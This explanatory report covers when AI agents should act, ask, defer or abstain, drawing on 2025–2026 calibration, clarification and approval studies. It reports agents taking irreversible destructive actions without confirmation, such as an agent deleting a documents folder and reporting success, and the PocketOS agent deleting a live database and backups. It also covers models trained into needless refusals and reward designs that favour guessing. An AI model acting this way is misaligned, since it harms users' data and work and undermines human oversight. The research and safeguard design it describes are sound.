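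Moon found that a model can defer too rarely or too often in a test with two sets of factual questions. When the outside rule was set using results from TriviaQA, it released too many answers on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At the 75% threshold, it released answers to 29% of the questions and scored worse than if it had released none. A rule set on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, though it still beat the "I abstain" instruction at the 50% threshold, but not clearly at 75%.

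Updating the model can have a similar effect. In all four model families, Moon compared the version after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example replies, with the version after preference training, where it learns which of two replies people or other models prefer. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points after preference training, while accuracy hardly changed. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.016, so the later version ranked its answers about as well as the earlier one. A developer who kept the old cut-off would release more wrong answers, but could correct this by rescaling the confidence scores.

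An update that improves the model can make the system defer too often. Suppose a new version raises the chance of success on each of the 200 hard tasks in the worked example from 20% to 70%. Attempting and checking each one would now cost 8.4 units, less than the 10 for deferring, but a router that relies on old results would keep deferring them. This would waste 320 units on every 1,000 tasks, and the log would not show the waste.

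The right threshold for releasing a finished result also depends on prices. If the stronger model becomes cheaper and the cost of deferring falls from 10 to 6, the threshold should rise from 75% to 85%. If the developer doesn't adjust it, the system will release results that it should now escalate.

Users complain about wrong answers but rarely know about needless deferrals, so a developer who relies on complaints may keep raising the threshold for attempting a task and see no reason to lower it. Recent outcomes from both kept and declined tasks can correct this. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* (2026) notes that even methods with formal guarantees need labelled examples from the same mix of tasks that the system will face.

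A modest number of labelled examples can be enough to set a deferral rule. For one 7-billion-parameter model at the 75% threshold, Moon found that a rule based on 100 labelled answers did worse than declining everything, while one based on 200 did better. Using all 2,540 labels improved the score only slightly further. The developer has to include tasks that the system declined before attempting them, because results from the tasks it kept can show that a threshold is too low but give little evidence that it is too high.

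## When should an agent ask a person before it acts?

An agent should ask first if a mistake could do serious, irreversible harm, unless the agent is very likely to be right. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that a user who spots a chatbot's error can discard the answer, while an agent with tools may already have changed something outside the conversation. In tests described in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), a request to cancel could match more than one record. In 63% of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B carried out an irreversible cancellation, its final message mentioned the other match, too late for the user to do anything about it.

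### Harm that a later check can't undo

In the earlier cost model, a failed attempt that the system catches costs only the attempt, *a*, and the deferral, *D*. Suppose that a failure also does harm *H*, whether or not a later check catches it. If the check is free and never wrong, an attempt costs *a* + (1 − *p*)(*D* + *H*) on average, so the agent should begin only if

*p* > (*a* + *H*)/(*D* + *H*).

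The table gives the chance of success above which an attempt is worthwhile. It uses the worked example's costs (*a* = 2, *D* = 10, *L* = 40) and imperfect check, which catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes.

| Harm from a failed attempt (*H*) | No later check | Imperfect check | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 61% | 20% |
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 60% |
| 40 | 90% | 88% | 84% |
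| 200 | 97% | 97% | 96% |

If the harm is 200, even a perfect check lowers the threshold by only half a percentage point, because most of the damage happens before the check. The decision then depends almost entirely on the agent's advance estimate, and Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents' advance estimates are far too high.

Asking a question can cost much less than handing over the task, because the agent still does the work. With *H* = 40 and a perfect check, a failure costs 50 more than a success. If a question costs 1 and the answer would prevent the failure, the agent should ask whenever the chance of that failure is above 2%.

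### Ability, clarity and permission

Suppose a manager asks an agent to delete the company's old customer records. If the agent can't work with the database, it should hand the task over. If it doesn't know whether "old" means two years without an order or five, it should ask the manager. The agent may also need approval from someone authorized to give it, because the deletion is permanent and the company may have to keep some of the records.

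An agent's confidence that it will succeed measures only whether it can do the task. If a request to delete records has two equally likely meanings, an agent that is 99% sure it can delete whichever records it selects has about a 50% chance of deleting the right ones. If the company has to keep the records, a more capable agent is more likely to cause harm by deleting them.

In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), an instruction began with making an archive copy of a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking for confirmation and reported success. The task was well within its ability, but the sudden change of scope suggested that the instruction might be a mistake.

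Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured the effects of unclear goals and unclear constraints separately. They removed or blurred either the goal, the context or the constraints in 48 tasks, then ran the tasks on 20 combinations of model and agent software. When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, it fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points. The agents were finishing the work in ways the user would not have allowed.

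The researchers also estimated how much the agents' own questions could have helped, by assuming that every run in which an agent asked a question would have gone as well as a run with a fully specified task. Under that assumption, the agents would have completed some of the unfinished work, but most of the rule violations would have remained. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists, so developers need to state such rules or enforce them outside the model.

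### Do agents ask when they should?

Agents often go ahead without asking even when they can't succeed without an answer. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested this with errands in simulated shopping, email and payment apps. An agent returning a shirt might find that the user had bought several, that the larger size was out of stock, or that the price had gone up. To succeed, it had to ask every necessary question and then complete the task. The table gives success rates for five models on tasks that involved only one of these problems.

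| Model | Impossible as requested | Unclear request | Needs confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 55.9% | 33.3% | 67.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 51.0% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.2% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 34.3% | 25.5% | 48.0% |

All five did worst on unclear requests. An agent has to stop when an item is out of stock, and a user can specify in advance when it should ask for confirmation, but nothing stops it from picking one of several shirts that fit an unclear request.

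Across all 516 tasks, including ones that combined these problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded 41.8% of the time. It completed 78.1% when it had the answers from the start and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to give any. Asking more questions did not reliably help. On failed tasks, agents asked at most 40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were unnecessary.

The gap was wider in *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), where each task lacked three to five pieces of information and the agent needed all of them. With everything supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of database tasks and 69.1% of coding tasks in at least one of three tries. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39.3% of database tasks and 9.4% of coding tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3% on database tasks and from 67.3% to 1.3% on coding tasks. The test is severe because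 the agent needs every missing piece. If an agent notices each one 61% of the time, as Claude did on the database tasks, and each is independent, it would notice all four in a task that lacks four only about 14% of the time.

Agents can make good use of the answers they get. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, shortened 500 bug reports and required agents to ask a simulated user for details. Claude Sonnet 4 then fixed 89% as many bugs as it did with the full reports, but Llama 3.1 70B fixed only 54% as many. The models didn't ask unless they were explicitly told to interact.

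Higher stakes do not seem to make agents more careful. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five combinations of model and agent software received 2,208 instructions for routine operations such as deleting an unused code branch. When the instruction named a unique target, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When it used a phrase like "the old one", that share fell to 8.6%. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear. But they acted about as often when a mistake would spread through a shared or live system and be impossible to undo (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

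Under the cost model, an agent would need far more confidence to act in the second situation. The researchers had turned off confirmation prompts and used mostly small models, so agents in ordinary use may act less often. Still, in the 2026 PocketOS incident, which Ji and colleagues cite, an agent reportedly working on a test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups.

A developer can use a rule outside the model to make an agent ask for approval when the stakes are high. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before any action in the "always" group, such as uploading a file, but scrolls without asking. Button clicks can have many different effects, so a separate language model decides whether the user needs to approve each one.

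### Look first, then ask

The best time to ask is often after the agent has looked around but before it has changed anything. On the database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the request. An agent won't think to ask "Which of these two tables holds the current prices?" until it has seen both tables. Reading files rarely does harm, so the agent can usually explore without asking permission.

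If an agent waits much longer to ask, the answer can come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the run. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was about the goal or an input, such as which data to use.

| Information supplied | Tool tasks, goal | Tool tasks, input | Coding, goal | Coding, input |
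|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On the short tool tasks, learning the goal 70% of the way through was no better than never learning it. On the coding tasks, even very late information was much better than none, although the abstract extends the tool-task result to all clarification after the midpoint. An agent can rewrite code, but a wrong first choice in a tool task of 6 to 20 actions may use up most of the run. Each column covers only 18 to 28 model-task pairs, so small differences between rows mean little.

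When models could choose whether and when to ask a person during a set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, on average 50% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### How often agents stop in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, gives the figures as 16.4% of turns for Claude's requests and 7.1% for interruptions, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

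Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%) and get approval (11%). Doubt about its own ability was not among these five reasons. Claude also classified the reasons, and the study can't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

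As users gain experience, they seem to rely less on approving each action in advance and more on stepping in when something goes wrong. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted a larger share of turns, about 9% compared with 5% for new users. Stepping in works for code edits, which users can reverse, but they can't retrieve a sent email by interrupting the agent.

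### Dry runs, drafts and reversible steps

A *dry run* lets the agent try an action without its permanent effects, so the system can decide after seeing the result and still prevent harm. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, which does this for coding agents' commands. Caper saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

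The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. For example, an agent might run a standard command to clear out old build files. In one project the command deletes only those files, but in another a hidden setting makes it delete the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which will happen. In a test where such behaviour was hidden inside tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of runs with the Caper system and at least 35.3% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the matching harmless commands.

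In the cost model, a dry run moves *H* to after the check, so the harm occurs only if the check misses the failure. With *H* = 40 and the imperfect check, the expected cost is

2 + *p* × 0.1 × 10 + (1 − *p*) × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 80) = 33 − 30*p*.

This cost is below 10, the cost of deferring, when *p* is above 77%. When the agent acts directly, the threshold is 88%. With a perfect check, it is 20%, the same as for a harmless action.

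Restoring a saved workspace can't undo anything already sent out of it, so Caper blocks outside network access during the trial. For an email or a payment, the agent can prepare a draft and leave the final step until someone approves it. The approval has to apply to that exact draft. *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that a log entry showing that someone approved an action doesn't identify which version they saw. Its system therefore checks that the pending action matches the approved one before carrying it out.

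The agent can also choose a first step that is easy to reverse. It could move the old customer records to an archive for 30 days before deleting them, or book a refundable ticket. If someone notices a mistake before the deadline, the only loss is the time it takes to restore the records or cancel the booking.

### What people catch when they approve actions

A request for approval prevents harm only if the person reads it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands or take similar actions. That could mean most of the actions are safe, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused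 about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user would. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its automated check. Even so, the fall during the session suggests that each extra request makes the others less useful.

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of causing 200 units of harm, an expected loss of 4 units. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous actions early in a session prevents 0.68 units of that loss on average, but only 0.20 units if the catch rate falls to 5% after 50 requests. If reading a request takes reviewer time worth 0.5 units, the request is worth sending early in the session but not after 50 others.

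People did better in a shorter test with plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They may have welcomed some of those they allowed, since 88% of this group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

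Setting rules in advance did not solve the problem. Another group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18. But the share of unrequested activity they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower, mostly because they approved more of it when asked.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let actions proceed automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effects clear.

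Fewer and more informative requests should work better. In the autonomy study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. If a system could identify these reliably and asked only about them, a person would see one request for every 125 actions. Asking people to approve a whole plan may also hold their attention, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents. But they may reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, and a sound plan can still contain a dangerous command.

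### A question now or a review later

Approving one action takes little time. Participants in Yan's study who approved all 18 actions spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. Reviewing finished work can take far longer. Experts in *GDPval* took 109 minutes on average.

A question at the start can prevent a second review, though the user still has to do the first. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a report should cover the calendar year or the financial year, and answering takes the user five minutes. If a wrong guess means another 109-minute review, asking saves time on average when the chance of guessing wrong is above about 5%. For a short note that takes five minutes to review, if the question takes two minutes to answer, that chance has to be above 40%. The agent should usually write the short note using its best guess and state the assumption at the top.

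These figures assume the question is useful. In *HiL-Bench*, only 26% of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on coding tasks addressed a real gap. At that rate, the user would spend about 19 minutes for each useful answer, and the break-even point for the long report would rise to about 17%. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined as agents asked more questions.

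A long task can take less time if a person checks the work at intervals instead of once at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) places these checks by weighing the time each takes against the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In a study with 48 participants, this cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred it.

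A question that takes the user a minute to answer could hold up the agent overnight if the user has gone home. The agent can reduce the delay by asking its questions together and continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answers. If no answer comes, it can still finish a draft using its best guess, but it shouldn't send emails or delete records based on that guess.

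## Can models be trained to make the decision better?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its actual success rate, often with little loss of accuracy. It helps less with predicting which attempts will fail, and the gains usually shrink on unfamiliar tasks. A poorly chosen reward can also train a model to guess, or to refuse tasks it could have done.

### What each estimate learns from

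A developer can train a model to estimate its chance of success before it attempts a task. The model first attempts each task several times, then learns to predict the share of successes from the task alone. To train the model to make an estimate after an attempt, the developer shows it a task with one result and trains it to predict whether that result is right.

If a model solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten, the training target for the advance estimate is 70%. The after-the-fact estimate is trained on ten separate examples, seven right and three wrong. A single attempt would be a poor target for the advance estimate because it can only give 0% or 100%. When the true rate is 70%, the target is typically off by about 46 percentage points with one attempt and 14 with ten.

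An early method, *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), mixed the signals available before and after an attempt. A model answered each training question once, then was trained on the correct answers, followed by "I am sure" if its own attempt had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The trained model answers first and then reports whether it is sure. In training, though, "I am unsure" always followed a correct answer, so the model could learn which questions it tended to miss but not what its wrong answers looked like.

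The researchers measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are mostly right. On familiar subjects from MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9% with this method and 51.9% with ordinary training. Results on unfamiliar subjects were mixed. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the method raised LLaMA-13B's score from 64.1% to 77.3% but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 78.1% to 74.6%. A variant of the method generally did better. It had the model answer each question ten times, then marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure.

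### Why honest confidence earns more

Later methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so always guessing maximizes the model's expected reward. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training with this kind of reward reduced abstention.

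Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is

correct − (*q* − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

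The second term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so the model gets the highest reward by reporting its true chance of being right. That reward is *p*², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

The table shows average rewards when the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right.

| Response | Correctness only | Correctness and calibration | Calibration only |
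|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, states 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Best guess, states 90% | 0.30 | −0.27 | −0.57 |
| Certainly wrong answer, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model rewarded only for correctness isn't penalized for exaggerating its confidence. If it is rewarded only for calibration, it gets the highest reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

Some other scoring rules can cause the same problem even when the reward includes correctness. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, the honest 30% guess earns −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer would earn more unless the model's best guess had at least about a 65% chance of being right.

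This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. A guess with honestly reported confidence never earns less than a certain failure, so the model should always answer and report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. The system still needs a separate threshold for deferring.

### Adding calibration to correctness

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. After answering, the model wrote a short analysis of its doubts and then stated its confidence. The researchers also tested it on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

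| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

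On HotpotQA, the combined reward greatly improved calibration and ranking with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other sets, ranking remained good, but the calibration error was seven times as large. A developer could reduce that error by rescaling the confidence, but would need outcomes from the new kind of question to do so.

The advantage over other signals was less consistent. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the correctness-trained model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the new method, but it had only 0.60 on the other datasets. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the separate confidence model reached 0.78 on mathematics problems, while the model trained with the combined reward reached only 0.67. On unfamiliar subjects, the separate confidence model scored 0.55 and the combined-reward model 0.60.

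Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from having the model write about its doubts. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis, and used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249.

*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps this reward but also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets its reward by comparing answers across questions. It sorts recent answers by confidence and finds the largest group of most-confident answers whose error rate stays within a chosen limit. This is closer to how a system uses confidence when it has to answer as many questions as possible at an acceptable error rate.

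### Teaching a small model to refuse

Shen and colleagues train a small model to refuse before writing an answer. Their method, SATER, first trains the model to answer briefly. The model answers each training question ten times, and they train it to prefer its shortest correct answer to its longest wrong one, provided the wrong one is more than 1.5 times as long. When they also used long correct answers as examples to avoid, average accuracy fell by more than two points.

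In the second stage, the shortened model answers every question ten more times, which gives an up-to-date success rate for each one. The researchers then create ten training examples per question, each starting with a request to respond at a confidence level from 0.1 to 1.0. If the success rate is above the requested level, the example continues with a correct answer. Otherwise, it continues with "Sorry, I can't answer that." A question with a success rate of 60% therefore gets an answer at level 0.5 and a refusal at level 0.7.

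A developer can then change how often the model defers by changing the threshold in the prompt. Moon found that untrained models largely ignored such thresholds. In a cascade, the ten responses to a question can all use the same level or a range of levels. With a range, answers given at higher levels count for more.

As an advance check, SATER beat three standard routers with each of three small models on all six sets of questions. Each router's score was the share of a perfect router's advantage over random routing that it achieved, assuming that the large model is always right. On the four sets whose training questions the researchers had used, SATER averaged 53% and the best competitor, a trained text classifier, averaged 35%. On the other two, SATER's average fell to 32% and the classifier's to 12%.

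The savings in computation described earlier depend on having a larger model to take over. Without one, each needless refusal leaves a user without an answer. Shen and colleagues suggest keeping a copy of the small model that hasn't been trained to defer, for cases where the system has to respond.

### Rewarding a useful refusal

A refusal is more useful if the model tells the user what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) includes a problem that gives an equation for *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. The ideal response is "I don't know", followed by an explanation that *y* is undefined.

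The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mix of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
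| "I don't know", right explanation | −1 | 1 |

During training, a small language model judged whether each explanation matched a reference. The next table compares the final model, Abstain-R1, with the original model and other versions.

| Version | Accuracy, answerable | Refused, answerable | Refused, unanswerable | Refused with right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
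| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Half the penalty for needless refusal | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| No penalty for needless refusal | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The original model refused answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Abstain-R1 did the reverse, so it learned to choose better which questions to refuse, as well as to refuse more. It refused more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, which refused 52.2% of them. Removing the penalty for needless refusals raised correct refusals further, but the model then also refused more than a third of the answerable questions.

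Even with the full penalty, Abstain-R1 seems to have refused many questions it could have been trained to solve. The version trained without unanswerable questions answered about 20 percentage points more of the answerable questions and got about 10 points more of them right. If the two versions did equally well on the other answerable questions, about half of the extra answers were correct.

The reward also doesn't teach the model to recognise its own limits. If a question is answerable but too hard for the model, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so the model scores better by guessing. Abstain-R1 learns to spot faulty questions, but a system would need another signal for sound questions that the model can't solve.

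Checking the explanation matters because a model can decline for a false reason. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about features added to Minecraft after the date of the documents the models could search. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the item didn't exist and so gave none. In tests without documents, turning on reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 points across 13 models, and more than half of the lost abstentions became denials of this kind.

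### Training agents to forecast failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies the Brier score to whole runs. The main test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each step, a Qwen2.5-7B agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the run would eventually succeed. In each training round, it attempted four tasks six times each. The target for its stated confidence was 1 at every step of a successful run and 0 at every step of a failed one, so the same reward trained estimates at the start, middle and end of a run.

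The study tested four versions of the reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent's success rate stayed at about 20%. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but it would also have scored about 0.054 by stating 5.7% confidence at every step.

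The AUROCs need similar care. The table compares the agent's confidence before and after training, with the range across the four rewards.

| Steps compared | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, all tasks | 0.74 | 0.74–0.80 |
| All steps, using only the step number | 0.82 | 0.83–0.85 |
| First step, all tasks | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| First step, same task | 0.53 | 0.45–0.60 |
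| First three steps, same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

Across all steps, a rule that gave earlier steps higher scores predicted success better than the agent's confidence did. Judging from the success rates per run and per step, failed runs were about four times as long as successful ones, so nearly all late steps came from failures. The rule would be useless for deciding whether to start a task, because it would give every task the same score at the first step.

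Training helped the agent recognise at the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. But both before and after training, its confidence at that step was near chance at separating successful and failed runs of the same task. Those runs differ little at that point, because they all begin with the same information and only the chosen action can vary.

The training may also favour recognising tasks over judging individual attempts. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers confidence for the whole task without showing how good attempts differ from bad ones. The study suggests training on signals that compare attempts at the same task. In a second text game, TextWorld, first-step confidence became better at separating good and bad attempts at the same task, but a control that rewarded only the format of the reply left it unclear whether the calibration reward was responsible.

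### Estimates that go stale

Training can make a previously useful signal unreliable. In the same study, the untrained agent's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. One score measured how concentrated those probabilities were. On recorded runs, its AUROC fell after training from 0.74 to 0.66 in ALFWorld, from 0.67 to 0.40 in TextWorld and from 0.81 to 0.43 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the last two, the trained agent's probabilities tended to be more concentrated on steps from failed runs, so a system that still relied on the score would have released the wrong runs.

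Refusals can also become outdated. SATER's training examples record what one version of the small model could do. If a developer reuses them after the model improves, they will teach it to refuse problems it can now solve. Shen and colleagues avoid one case of this by measuring the model's success again after the first stage of training.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's confidence throughout training, because each round scores confidence against the current model's answers. Damani and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason their method worked on unfamiliar questions. The adjustment stops when training ends, so the accuracy of the model's confidence needs to be measured again after any later update.

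### Poor transfer to new tasks

*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that training a model to abstain can make it refuse or answer too often. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), earlier work found that abstention learned from examples generalises poorly to new subjects and models.

One reason may be that a model learns two different things from the same training. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to choose the right option. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on held-out topics. Part of that rise may come from a change of method, since the untrained models stated a number while the trained ones used an added output layer.

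The models' predictions of success followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other questions they more closely followed consistency, which is how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong. On medical questions with four options, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It never predicted less than a 25% chance of success, even on questions where it almost always chose the same wrong answer.

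On an unfamiliar subject, such an advance check is therefore similar to drawing several answers and seeing whether they agree. It uses much less computation because it needs no sampled answers, but it has the same weakness when a model has firmly learned something false. Before relying on the check for a new subject, a developer should collect outcomes on that subject, especially for questions the model keeps answering the same way.
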